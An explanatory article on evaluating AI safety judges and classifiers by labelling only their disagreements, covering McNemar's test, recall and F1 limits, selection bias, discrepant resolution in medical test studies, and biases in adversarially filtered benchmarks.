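Readers need to know who decided the adjudicated cases, by what rule, how often the decision overruled each judge, and how many cases were left out. The joint exercise excluded attempts that annotators marked as impossible to assess, and some annotators used that option more readily than others. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who sent every disagreement to the expert would report that the expert decided 250 cases, or 2.5%, and that no human checked the other 9,750 verdicts.

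## Comparing two systems by labelling only their disagreements

An evaluator who wants to know which of two judges is more accurate, and by how much, needs expert labels only for the cases where the judges disagree. This leaves most verdicts unchecked, but labelling the whole pool would give exactly the same answer.

### Why the agreements cancel out

Give each judge a score of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and write *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* for the scores of A and B on transcript *i*. For a pool of *n* transcripts:

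error(*A*) − error(*B*) = (1/*n*) × Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

When the judges give the same verdict on a transcript, they are either both right or both wrong. Either way, *aᵢ* equals *bᵢ* and the transcript adds 0 to the sum. Only disagreements can change the sum, so the evaluator can leave the other transcripts unlabelled.

In the example of 10,000 transcripts, A is right on 170 of the 250 disagreements: 30 harmful transcripts that only A flags and 140 harmless ones that only B flags. B is right on the other 80. A is therefore right on 90 more transcripts than B, so its error rate on the whole pool is exactly 0.9 percentage points lower.

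The proof holds regardless of how the judges work or how often they make the same mistake. If they shared 7,000 errors instead of 70, A would still lead by 0.9 points. Shared errors cancel completely here because both judges assess the same transcript, whereas in the survey simulations they cancelled only in part.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, write the result as a product:

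difference in error = disagreement rate × difference in error on the disagreements

For A and B, the difference in accuracy is 2.5% × (68% − 32%) = 0.9 points. The term in parentheses can't exceed 100%, so the judges' accuracies can't differ by more than 2.5 points. An evaluator who wouldn't care about a gap of that size doesn't need any labels.

Wrong labels do affect the result, because on a yes/no question each one credits the wrong judge. If the expert mislabelled a random 10% of the 250 transcripts, A's lead would shrink on average from 0.9 points to 0.72. Labelling the rest of the pool wouldn't correct this, because where the judges agree, a label changes both their scores equally. Paying a second expert to read the same transcripts would be more useful.

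### Testing whether the lead is due to chance

If the evaluator cares only about these 10,000 transcripts, A's lead is a fact and needs no statistical test. Usually, though, the transcripts are a sample of what the judges will assess in future. *McNemar's test*, published in 1947, checks whether two equally accurate judges could have produced such a lead by chance. Each of them would be equally likely to be right on any disagreement, so the split between them should look like a series of coin tosses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

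(170 − 80)² ÷ (170 + 80) = 8,100 ÷ 250 = 32.4

Two equally accurate judges would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons and reach 32.4 in fewer than one in 10 million. The formula doesn't use the 9,750 agreements. They affect only the size of the lead in percentage points, since 90 extra correct verdicts would be a lead of 9 points in a pool of 1,000 and 0.09 points in a pool of 100,000.

With few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 problems. The new method alone solves eight problems, and the old method alone solves one. The new method therefore leads by seven problems, or 35 percentage points, but the evidence is nine disagreements. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 about 3.9% of the time.

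The choice of formula can determine whether a result near the usual 5% threshold counts as significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the language models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions from a public test and found that their accuracies differed by 0.46 percentage points. The probability of such a gap by chance was 4.9% by the approximate formula and 5.4% by the exact one.

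Giving both judges the same transcripts makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult sample tends to affect both. If the evaluator had tested A and B on separate samples, each would have needed about 1.5 times as many transcripts for the same precision. Kotawala found a larger difference across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, where the standard formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

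McNemar's test can overstate the evidence when cases are related. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. That was too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size for four of the pairs, or for six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. A safety evaluator has the same problem if many of the 250 disagreements come from rewordings of one attack, since they may all reflect a single weakness in one judge.

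### Labelling only some of the disagreements

The evaluator may not be able to afford all 250 labels. Suppose the expert reads 100 of the disagreements, chosen at random, and finds A right on 68 and B right on 32. The estimated lead is:

(250 ÷ 10,000) × (68 − 32) ÷ 100 = 0.9 points

The margin of error is about 0.35 points either way. A random sample of the whole pool would need about 4,300 labels to be as precise, because nearly all of them would go to transcripts on which the systems agree, which cancel out of the comparison. The labelled disagreements have to be chosen at random, because an evaluator who picked the most striking ones, as in a maximum discrepancy competition, couldn't scale up the result this way.

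Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, worked out which cases to label for the best chance of detecting a real difference between two models. For a yes/no question, if the evaluator has no idea which model is right in any given case, their solution is to sample the disagreements at random. They also tested a more elaborate version that uses the models' own probabilities. It needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling from all cases to pick the better model equally often, and the simple version did almost as well.

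### Missed harm and false alarms

Accuracy is often not what a safety evaluator wants to compare. *Recall*, the share of harmful transcripts that a judge flags, is more relevant when missed harm is the main concern. A and B flag the same harmful transcripts in the agreement set, so the difference again comes from the disagreements. A catches 30 harmful transcripts that B misses, and B catches 10 that A misses. If *H* is the number of harmful transcripts in the pool:

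recall(*A*) − recall(*B*) = (30 − 10) ÷ *H*

The labels show that A has the higher recall but not by how much, because *H* includes harmful transcripts in the unlabelled agreement set. The table shows what the evaluator can conclude from different sets of labels.

| Transcripts labelled | Possible values of *H* | A's lead in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 disagreements | 40 to 9,790 | 0.2 to 50 points |
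| Disagreements and the 150 that both judges flag | 160 to 9,760 | 0.2 to 12.5 points |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 10 points |

The extra 150 labels also give the exact ratio of the two recalls. A flags 150 harmful transcripts and B flags 130, so A's recall is 150/130 (about 1.15) times B's, whatever *H* is. The labels also give each judge's precision, the share of its flagged transcripts that are harmful, which is 60% for A and 43% for B.

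Medical researchers use this ratio when they can't justify an invasive test on people who appear healthy. *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions* (Coibion et al., 1994) reports the ratio for two screening tests. There were no biopsies from women with negative screening results, so neither test's recall could be calculated.

*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* also estimated each test's recall, on the argument that a woman who tested negative on all three screening tests almost certainly didn't have the disease. A safety evaluator can't rely on that argument for judges like A and B, which both miss the same fifth of the harmful transcripts.

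The difference in false alarm rates is much easier to determine when harm is rare. In the disagreement set, A wrongly flags 70 harmless transcripts and B wrongly flags 140, so B's false alarm rate is higher by 70 ÷ (10,000 − *H*). That difference is between 0.70 and 0.78 percentage points for any *H* from 40 to 1,000, so a rough estimate of the harm rate is enough.

In this example A catches more harm and raises fewer false alarms. If one judge caught more harm and the other raised fewer false alarms, the judge that scored higher on a combined measure such as balanced accuracy could depend on *H*. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of harmless transcripts that a judge passes.

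### When the F1 ranking can reverse

F1 combines recall and precision in a single score:

F1 = 2 × harmful transcripts flagged ÷ (all harmful transcripts + all transcripts flagged)

If judge A catches more harmful transcripts than judge B while flagging fewer transcripts in total, A must have a higher F1. The ranking can be uncertain when the judge that catches more harmful transcripts also flags more in total.

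Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, show this with ten cases, which could be transcripts. Two judges both flag three of them and both pass four. The first judge flags the remaining three, which the second passes. An expert labels those three and finds that only one is harmful. Suppose the evaluator also knows that exactly four of the ten are harmful. Three harmful transcripts must then be among the seven on which the judges agree, and which judge has the higher F1 score depends on how many of those three both judges flagged.

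| | Neither judge flagged the other three harmful transcripts | Both judges flagged them |
|---|---|---|
| First judge's F1 | 2 × 1 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.20 | 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.80 |
| Second judge's F1 | 2 × 0 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0 | 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.86 |
| First judge's accuracy | 20% | 80% |
| Second judge's accuracy | 30% | 90% |

The second judge's accuracy is ten points higher in both columns, as the cancellation proof requires, but the F1 ranking reverses from one column to the other. The first judge's three extra flags catch one harmful transcript and add two false alarms, which gives it the higher F1 if its other flags are all wrong and the lower F1 if they are all right.

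The researchers then compared pairs of real classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malicious software, with 500 cases per task. In their main test, after all the disagreements were labelled, either classifier could still have had the higher F1, by at least 0.01, in 20.5% of pairs. Also knowing the number of positive cases reduced this to 10.5%. These percentages count pairs where a reversal was possible, and the study doesn't estimate how likely one was. If two classifiers flag equally many cases, the one that catches more positives in the disagreement set always has the higher F1.

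Across all tasks, the two classifiers disagreed on an average of 54.5 of the 500 cases. Labelling those, plus about 20 well-chosen cases on which they agreed, was usually enough to pick a classifier whose F1 was guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better one's.

### The worst group and the most confident verdicts

An evaluator may want the judge with the lowest error rate on its worst group. Rittler and Chaudhuri point out that disagreement labels aren't enough to identify that judge. Suppose two judges disagree on 10% of English transcripts and 10% of Portuguese ones. The first two rows of the table include only their errors on those disagreements. The other two rows also include errors that both judges make on another 5% of the Portuguese transcripts.

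| | English | Portuguese | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, disagreements only | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Second judge, disagreements only | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| First judge, all errors | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Second judge, all errors | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The first judge looks better until the shared errors are counted, which makes Portuguese the worst group for both judges. The shared errors still cancel within each language, but the evaluator has to know that Portuguese is the harder language before comparing the judges on it. To solve this, Rittler and Chaudhuri estimate the shared error rate separately for each group. This takes fairly little labelling because one estimate per group serves every judge.

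Measures that use a judge's confidence create a different difficulty. An evaluator might accept a judge's most confident verdicts automatically and send the others to people. A good judge for this purpose makes its mistakes where it is least confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes measuring this with AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. The evaluator sorts the verdicts from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time, tracking accepted mistakes as a share of the whole pool. AUGRC is that share averaged over all possible stopping points. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better.

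A mistake in the most confident verdict counts at almost every stopping point, while a mistake in the least confident one counts only at the end. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the weight of a mistake in position *r*, counting the most confident verdict as position 0:

weight = (*n* − *r* − ½) ÷ *n*²

In his smallest example, two classifiers give the same answers on two cases but rank them in opposite orders of confidence. Suppose two judges both call two transcripts harmless, and A is more confident about the first while B is more confident about the second. A mistake adds 0.375 to a judge's score if it is in the more confident verdict and 0.125 if it is in the other. If only the first transcript is harmful, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.125, so B is better. If only the second is harmful, A is better. The judges give the same verdicts and so are equally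 accurate, but their ranking still depends on the labels. The agreements no longer cancel, because the same mistake adds more to one judge's score than to the other's.

Kuboyama compared groups of four or eight classifiers under 108 conditions, using nine data sets. Labelling every case on which any of the classifiers disagreed identified the most accurate one in all 108 conditions, but did not identify the one with the best AUGRC in any of them. On average, the classifiers disagreed on 20.9% of the cases. To be certain which classifier had the best AUGRC, an evaluator would also have had to label cases on which they agreed, amounting to at least another 41% of the pool even with perfect luck in choosing them.

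These numbers are high partly because Kuboyama required certainty about the exact winner. In ten comparisons of ways to measure an image classifier's confidence, finding the winner took 68% to 91% of the 10,000 labels. Accepting any method whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. An evaluator who accepts a small chance of error could probably use fewer labels, but some would still have to come from the agreement set.

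### Recovering levels from a known baseline

Labelling only the disagreements shows the difference between the two systems' accuracies, but not the accuracy of either one. A's accuracy on the disagreements, for instance, is 68%, far below its 98.5% on the whole pool. But an evaluator who already knows one system's accuracy on the pool can use the difference to calculate the other's.

*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) used this approach to compare two versions of a neural network that screens out false alarms from implanted heart monitors. The monitors record suspected episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm. The researchers had updated the network to improve its *specificity*, the share of recordings without AF that it correctly dismisses. They ran both versions on 4,302 recordings from 771 patients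 and had experts label only the 307 on which the versions disagreed, 93% fewer than labelling the full set.

They also needed two figures from an earlier study. One was the old version's specificity, 72.7%. The other was the share of recordings that showed AF, 61.5%, which implied that 1,657 of the new recordings did not. Both versions are right about the same AF-free recordings in the agreement set, so:

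new specificity = old specificity + (AF-free recordings only the new version got right − those only the old version got right) ÷ all AF-free recordings

The published results imply that the difference in the brackets was about 245:

72.7% + 245 ÷ 1,657 = 87.5%

To check the method, the researchers had experts label every recording in a second set of 1,372, from 331 different patients. The new version's specificity in this set was 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old version's was 81.4%, well above the assumed 72.7%. The improvement was 7.5 points, compared with 14.8 in the first set. Because the patients were different, both results could be correct, so the comparison doesn't refute the method, but it does show how much a baseline can vary between groups of patients. If the old version's specificity had also been 81.4% in the first set, the same 307 labels would have implied a specificity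 of about 96% for the new version.

The 14.8-point improvement depends only on the labels and the assumed number of AF-free recordings. The 87.5% also depends on the assumed baseline of 72.7%, and any error in that baseline shifts it by the same amount. Musgrove and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong AF rate in simulations but not of a wrong baseline, though they name changes in the data over time as a limitation.

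The assumptions can be checked without labels by counting the recordings the old version classified as AF. The assumed rates and the old version's recall of 98.8% imply about 3,066 such recordings, but there were only 2,912, so at least one assumption must have been inaccurate. The new version's specificity would be about 86% if AF was less common than assumed, at about 56% of recordings, or about 97% if the old version's specificity was higher than assumed, at about 82%.

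Labelling a sample of the agreements could show which explanation is right, which labelling the disagreements can't do. About 10% of the 2,640 recordings that both versions classified as AF would be false alarms under the first explanation, but only 1–2% would be under the second.

The same approach could work for safety judges. If an earlier audit had found that B catches 65% of harmful transcripts, and the evaluator knew that this pool contained 200 of them, A's recall would be 65% + 20/200 = 75%. But if attackers had since started using a code that neither judge can read, the calculation would still give 75%. The baseline is most likely to be out of date when the inputs have changed, which is often why the evaluator is running a new test.

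### When agreement doesn't mean the same outcome

The cancellation proof requires that whenever two systems agree, they get the same score on the measure the evaluator is comparing. Two judges of the same transcript meet this condition for accuracy, but two chatbots answering the same prompt often don't, because each writes its own answer.

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 risky prompts to models A and B and sorts the replies into compliance and refusal. To reduce labelling, the evaluator plans to have an expert grade only the replies to the 100 prompts where one model complies and the other refuses. The table shows what the expert would find by grading every reply, assuming that all refusals are harmless.

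| Replies | Prompts | Harmful answers from A | Harmful answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 700 | 20 | 35 |
| Only A complies | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Only B complies | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Both refuse | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 32 | 43 |

On the 100 graded prompts, A gives 12 harmful answers and B gives 8, so B looks safer by 0.4 percentage points across all 1,000 prompts. But B gives 15 more harmful answers than A on the prompts where both models comply, which were not graded. A is therefore safer by 1.1 points overall, and an evaluator who relied on the graded prompts would choose the wrong model.

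Answers that aren't refusals vary widely in safety. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. A judge model rated 52.1% of direct answers unsafe, compared with 18.7% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Answers that stayed on the original topic but avoided detail were no safer than direct ones, at 58.1%. Outright refusals were extremely rare, so sorting the replies by whether they refused would have put almost every prompt in the agreement set and hidden nearly all the differences in safety.

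The same problem can arise among unsafe answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained to use safe completion, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. On prompts about biological weapons and other biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. So even when an expert judges both answers to a prompt unsafe, they cancel out of the comparison only if the evaluator is counting unsafe answers. If the evaluator is measuring potential harm, the two answers can have very different scores.

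Skipping a prompt because a judge labelled both answers harmless could also hide a real difference, since one answer may be harmful and the other not. Labelling only the disagreements is safe when matching outputs must have the same label, as when two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice test or two agents leave a database in exactly the same state. For free-text answers, the evaluator also has to grade the prompts on which both models comply, or a random sample of them.

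## How measuring only on disagreements biases a result

Labelling the transcripts on which two judges disagree shows exactly how much their accuracies differ. But estimating most absolute rates from those labels, such as the harm rate or either judge's accuracy, gives misleading results, because the judges' verdicts determine which transcripts the expert reads, and those transcripts aren't typical of the full set. This is *selection bias*, the systematic error that arises when the choice of cases isn't independent of the quantity being measured. Collecting more disagreements doesn't reduce it.

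In the example of 10,000 transcripts, suppose the expert labels all 250 disagreements and the evaluator reports the results as if they described the whole pool.

| Quantity | Disagreement set | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 16% | 2% |
| A's accuracy | 68% | 98.5% |
| B's accuracy | 32% | 97.6% |
| A's recall | 75% | 75% |
| B's recall | 25% | 65% |
| Harmless transcripts that A wrongly flags | 33% | 1.0% |
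| Harmless transcripts that B wrongly flags | 67% | 1.7% |

Harmful transcripts are eight times as common in the disagreement set as in the pool because the judges disagree on them more often. A and B disagree on 40 of the 200 harmful transcripts (20%) but on 210 of the 9,800 harmless ones (2.1%). The two recall figures for A match by coincidence.

Exactly one judge is right in each yes/no disagreement, so the two judges' scores on the disagreement set add up to 100%. Even two judges that were each 99.9% accurate would average 50% on their disagreements. Each judge's score therefore depends on the judge it is paired with. Suppose the evaluator replaces B with a better judge, C, which makes only 60 mistakes in the whole pool, 30 of them on transcripts that A also gets wrong. A and C disagree on 150 transcripts, and A is right on 30 of those. A's score falls from 68% to 20%, although none of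 its verdicts has changed.

Adjusting for the higher harm rate wouldn't fix these figures. About 93% of A's flags would be correct in an otherwise typical sample with a harm rate of 16%, but only 30% are correct in the disagreement set, because it leaves out every item that B also flags.

### Treating agreement as correct

An evaluator who sees this problem might try to label the rest of the pool. The expert has already labeled the 250 transcripts on which the judges disagree, so the evaluator uses the judges' shared verdict as the label for the other 9,750. The pool then appears to contain 190 harmful transcripts, 150 flagged by both judges and 40 found by the expert.

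That gives a harm rate of 1.9%, which is close to the true 2% only by luck. The evaluator has counted 30 harmless transcripts as harmful and 40 harmful ones as harmless, and these errors nearly cancel. The estimate would still have been 1.9% if both judges had missed the same 400 harmful transcripts and the true rate had been 5.6%.

The recall figures have no such luck:

A's apparent recall = (150 + 30) ÷ 190 = 94.7%

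B's apparent recall = (150 + 10) ÷ 190 = 84.2%

The true recall figures are 75% and 65%. The shortcut overstates both because of two errors. Its count of harmful transcripts omits the 40 that both judges miss, so those misses don't lower either judge's measured recall. It also counts the 30 false alarms that both judges raise as catches. If the expert's labels are right, the shortcut can therefore overstate a judge's recall but never understate it. A developer who required a recall of at least 90% would approve A, which misses a quarter of the harmful transcripts.

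Each judge's measured error rate is also too low by 0.7 percentage points, the rate of shared errors. The gap between the judges' accuracies is still correct, at 0.9 points.

### The same shortcut in medicine

Medical researchers have used this shortcut for decades, calling it *discrepant resolution* or *discrepant analysis*. They run a new test and an older, imperfect one on the same patients, then run a third test, the resolver, only on patients whose first two results disagree. They correct the older test's results to match the resolver, then measure the new test against the corrected results.

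The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises against measuring only on disagreements. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition.

| New test | Older test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
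| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, so its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is 86.3%. The two tests agree on 211 patients and are both wrong about 7 of them. A researcher who uses discrepant resolution doesn't find these 7 errors, because the resolver examines only the 9 patients on whom the tests disagree.

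Even a perfect resolver leads to the wrong answer. It confirms the 5 patients whom only the new test found, and the researcher adds them to the 40 on whom both tests were positive. It also confirms 1 of the 4 patients whom only the older test found. The researcher now believes that 46 patients have the condition and that the new test found 45 of them:

apparent sensitivity = 45 ÷ 46 = 97.8%

The calculation leaves out the six patients both tests missed, and it counts one healthy patient with two positive results as a success.

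The corrected results also agree more closely with the new test, on 99.5% of patients instead of 95.9%. This increase is not evidence of quality, because the procedure can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that tossing a coin would also raise the figure. Coin tosses would settle four or five of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor on average, raising agreement to about 98%. In its guidance, the FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison.

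Resolving the disagreements can show how much the two tests differ in overall accuracy among the patients in the study. The new test was right for 8 of the disputed patients and the older test for 1, so the new test's accuracy was higher by 7 in 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The guidance says that resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often but not by how much, which is too strong for this case. The guidance is correct for sensitivity, and for any group of patients in which the condition is more or less common than in the study.

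The guidance also warns that a resolver that can be wrong provides little or no usable information about the new test. A stronger model used to settle disagreements between two safety judges is a resolver of this kind. Running the same two judges again is no better, since the FDA says that repeating either original test doesn't provide useful information about performance.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

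Discrepant resolution became especially controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories began to replace cell culture with tests that detect the genetic material of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. Culture rarely gives a false positive, but it misses many infections. When a better test finds those infections, they are counted as false positives in a comparison with culture. Discrepant resolution was an attempt to correct this error.

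Green, Black and colleagues (1998) partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They compared its bias with that of the practical alternative, treating culture as the truth. For specificity, they concluded that its bias is small and generally less than culture's. For sensitivity, the result depends critically on whether culture's own specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

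For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 people have an infection. The new test finds 45 of them and never gives a false positive. Culture finds 35, including 32 whom the new test also finds. Researchers then retest the 13 people who are positive only on the new test, as in the procedure that Green and colleagues studied, and reclassify them as infected.

| Measure of the new test | True value | With culture as the truth | With discrepant resolution |
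|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if culture gives no false positives | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Sensitivity if culture gives 10 false positives | 90% | 71% | 78% |
| Specificity in either case | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Culture still has a specificity of 99% if it gives ten false positives among 950 uninfected people. But nobody retests those ten, so the new test appears to miss ten infections that don't exist, and its apparent sensitivity falls by 16 points. In this example, discrepant resolution gives the better estimate of specificity, while its estimate of sensitivity is closer to the truth in one case and further away in the other.

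Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. Alula Hadgu and William Miller, two of the method's main critics, objected to the procedure itself because the new test's results help determine who is retested, and so who counts as infected. The standard used to assess the new test therefore depends partly on that test's own results.

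The critics have the stronger argument when the two tests share errors. In the example above, only two infected people test negative on both. Suppose ten more did, perhaps because their swabs were taken poorly and picked up no bacteria. The new test's true sensitivity would fall to 75%, but discrepant resolution would still give 94% if culture had no false positives. Researchers can't detect these shared errors without retesting some of the people on whom the tests agree. The defence is also weakest for sensitivity, which corresponds to a judge's recall, the measure that matters most in safety evaluation.

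The patient-infected-status algorithm, one replacement for discrepancy analysis, compares a new test with up to four other results from the same person and counts the person as infected if at least two are positive. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012), which Hadgu co-wrote, found that this algorithm can also be highly biased. In their systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues report that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis. They describe modified versions that also retest some of the patients on whom the tests agree, but say more research is needed to show whether these remove enough of the bias.

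Practice has only partly changed. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, tested further only when the new test and the reference test disagreed, and then went with the majority of three results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the disagreements and reported the findings, but didn't use them to recalculate the test's performance. This is safer because readers can learn from the disputed cases without getting an inflated estimate of the test's performance.

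### Benchmarks that select against one model

AI researchers can introduce a similar bias when they build a benchmark from cases that models find difficult. This is a reasonable choice because a test on which every model scores 95% can't distinguish between the models. But the resulting scores depend on which model the researchers used to select the cases.

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on 1,000 questions and make independent errors. A researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model gets wrong. The first model scores 0% on these and the second scores 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A third model that is just as accurate but shares 60 of the first model's 100 errors would score 40%. An evaluator who used jailbreaks collected for working on one chatbot to test others would put the first chatbot at a disadvantage in the same way.

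Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using a filtering method called AFLite. AFLite takes one model as the adversary and trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the text. It removes the test questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly, then repeats until few questions are left to remove. The researchers used each of 18 models as the adversary on four language tests and scored all 18 on each filtered set.

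Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%. Scores fell most for models built from the same base model as the adversary. The ranking of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Because all the scores were between 35% and 45%, a few questions could change a model's rank by several places, so some of these changes were probably noise.

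Filtering doesn't always change the ranking much. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, kept 7,262 of 23,250 questions after removing those that models could answer without relying much on the image and those that no longer separated the models. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 percentage points, but the scores were still widely spread, and the rank correlation between the rankings before and after filtering was 0.98.

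Even there, the gaps changed size. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 77.3 to 65.2 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini from 69.6 to 51.3, so Gemini's lead grew from 7.7 points to 13.9. The researchers regard the old scores as inflated by shortcuts, which is reasonable for measuring how well a model understands images. Neither score measures how often a model would answer ordinary users' questions correctly, because neither test set is a random sample of those questions.

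### Disputed cases and wrong labels

Selecting a model's failures also selects wrong labels. When a benchmark's label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. Suppose 2% of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong, and a model is really 95% accurate, with errors unrelated to those in the labels. Its apparent failures come from two sources:

the model is wrong and the label is right: 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9% of cases

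the model is right and the label is wrong: 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9% of cases

Wrong labels therefore make up 28% of the apparent failures, 14 times their share of the whole test. For a model that is 99% accurate, they make up 67%. As a model gets more accurate, a benchmark built from its apparent failures increasingly measures agreement with the labellers' mistakes.

For this reason, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) avoided selecting cases that models failed when they built *CoverBench*. The benchmark tests whether models can judge if a claim is true according to a long document, such as a financial report. The researchers chose cases partly by disagreement between two models of similar ability. When the two disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, and the researchers can find these cases without consulting the labels. If wrong labels were scattered at random, 2% of the labels in the disagreement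 set would be wrong, the same as in the full set.

This is a good argument for choosing disagreements over failures, but it depends on wrong labels being unrelated to whether the models disagree. People and models may both struggle with ambiguous examples, which would make wrong labels more common than average among the examples where models disagree. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. But AFLite uses the labels to decide which questions to remove, so their result doesn't show how strong the effect would be for disagreements between models.

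Jacovi and colleagues also chose claims that models judged wrongly when they saw the claim without the document. Without the document, a model can only guess, rely on a superficial clue or recall the answer from its training, so its error doesn't suggest that the label is wrong. Checks of ten random cases from each source found at most one wrong label in the data sets they kept, but they dropped another data set because too many of its labels were wrong. Ten cases per source are enough to rule out a very high error rate but not a moderate one.

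### Scoring the model that chose the cases

Jacovi and colleagues marked four models' results on CoverBench as unreliable because those models had helped create the benchmark. Mixtral and Starling, the pair whose disagreements guided the selection of examples, scored between 45 and 52 on a scale where 50 is random guessing. Since two models average about 50% on their own disagreements, the low scores may partly reflect the selection. Many of the false claims were also wrong answers that Mixtral, GPT-4o and a Gemma model had given to questions, and a model might be especially bad at rejecting its own wrong answers.

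*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in data from the language-learning company Duolingo. The task is to decide from a short text whether the speaker is, for example, a child, a parent or a vegetarian. Duolingo had about 195,000 texts with unreliable labels. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label a portion of them, then drew a sample in which Claude disagreed with the old label about twice as often as it agreed. Annotators relabelled the sample under clearer rules, and the researchers used it to test four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

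The sampling lowers scores considerably. Suppose Claude contradicts the old labels on 10% of texts and is right in 60% of those disputes, and that every label it agrees with is correct. Its accuracy is 96% on all the texts, but 73% on a sample with two disputed texts for every undisputed one. In the actual study, the four models' F1 scores for recognising a child were between 0.39 and 0.44 on the relabelled sample, but above 0.7 on the larger test set it came from. The larger set isn't representative of ordinary texts either, because the researchers gave it roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, while positive cases are rare in the original data.

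It is harder to tell whether the selection helped or hurt Claude compared with the other three models. If the annotators mostly upheld the old labels, the sample is full of Claude's mistakes, which puts Claude at a disadvantage. If they mostly overturned them, the sample is full of cases that Claude got right and people had got wrong, which favours Claude. The new labels often differed from the old ones. For the "child" label, the chance-corrected agreement between them was only 0.12, although some of that difference came from the new rules. Claude had the best score on five of the nine labels, but it is unclear from this result how much the selection contributed.

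As precautions, Gao and colleagues didn't show Claude's answers to the main annotators, and they had a senior expert review some of the disputed cases. This protects the labels from Claude's influence but doesn't change which texts are in the sample. The researchers caution that the sample is not unbiased and that readers should treat Claude's scores with care. For the publicly released part of the data, they reported results from GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to select the texts.

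### Keeping only the cases on which judges agree

An evaluator who does the reverse, and discards the disputed cases as too unclear to score, makes the judges look better than they are. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, both judges are right on 9,680 of the 9,750 agreements. Each would score 99.3%, compared with true accuracies of 98.5% for A and 97.6% for B. A's lead disappears because judges who gave the same verdicts always get the same score. The measured harm rate falls from 2% to 1.6%, because the discarded transcripts include 40 of the 200 harmful ones. If the evaluator also assumed the agreed verdicts were correct instead of labelling those transcripts, both judges would appear perfect.

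The FDA guidance calls the medical version of this problem *spectrum bias*. A study that includes only very healthy and very sick patients omits the people who are hardest to diagnose, which makes the test look better than it is. The guidance also advises against discarding unclear results and suggests calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative.

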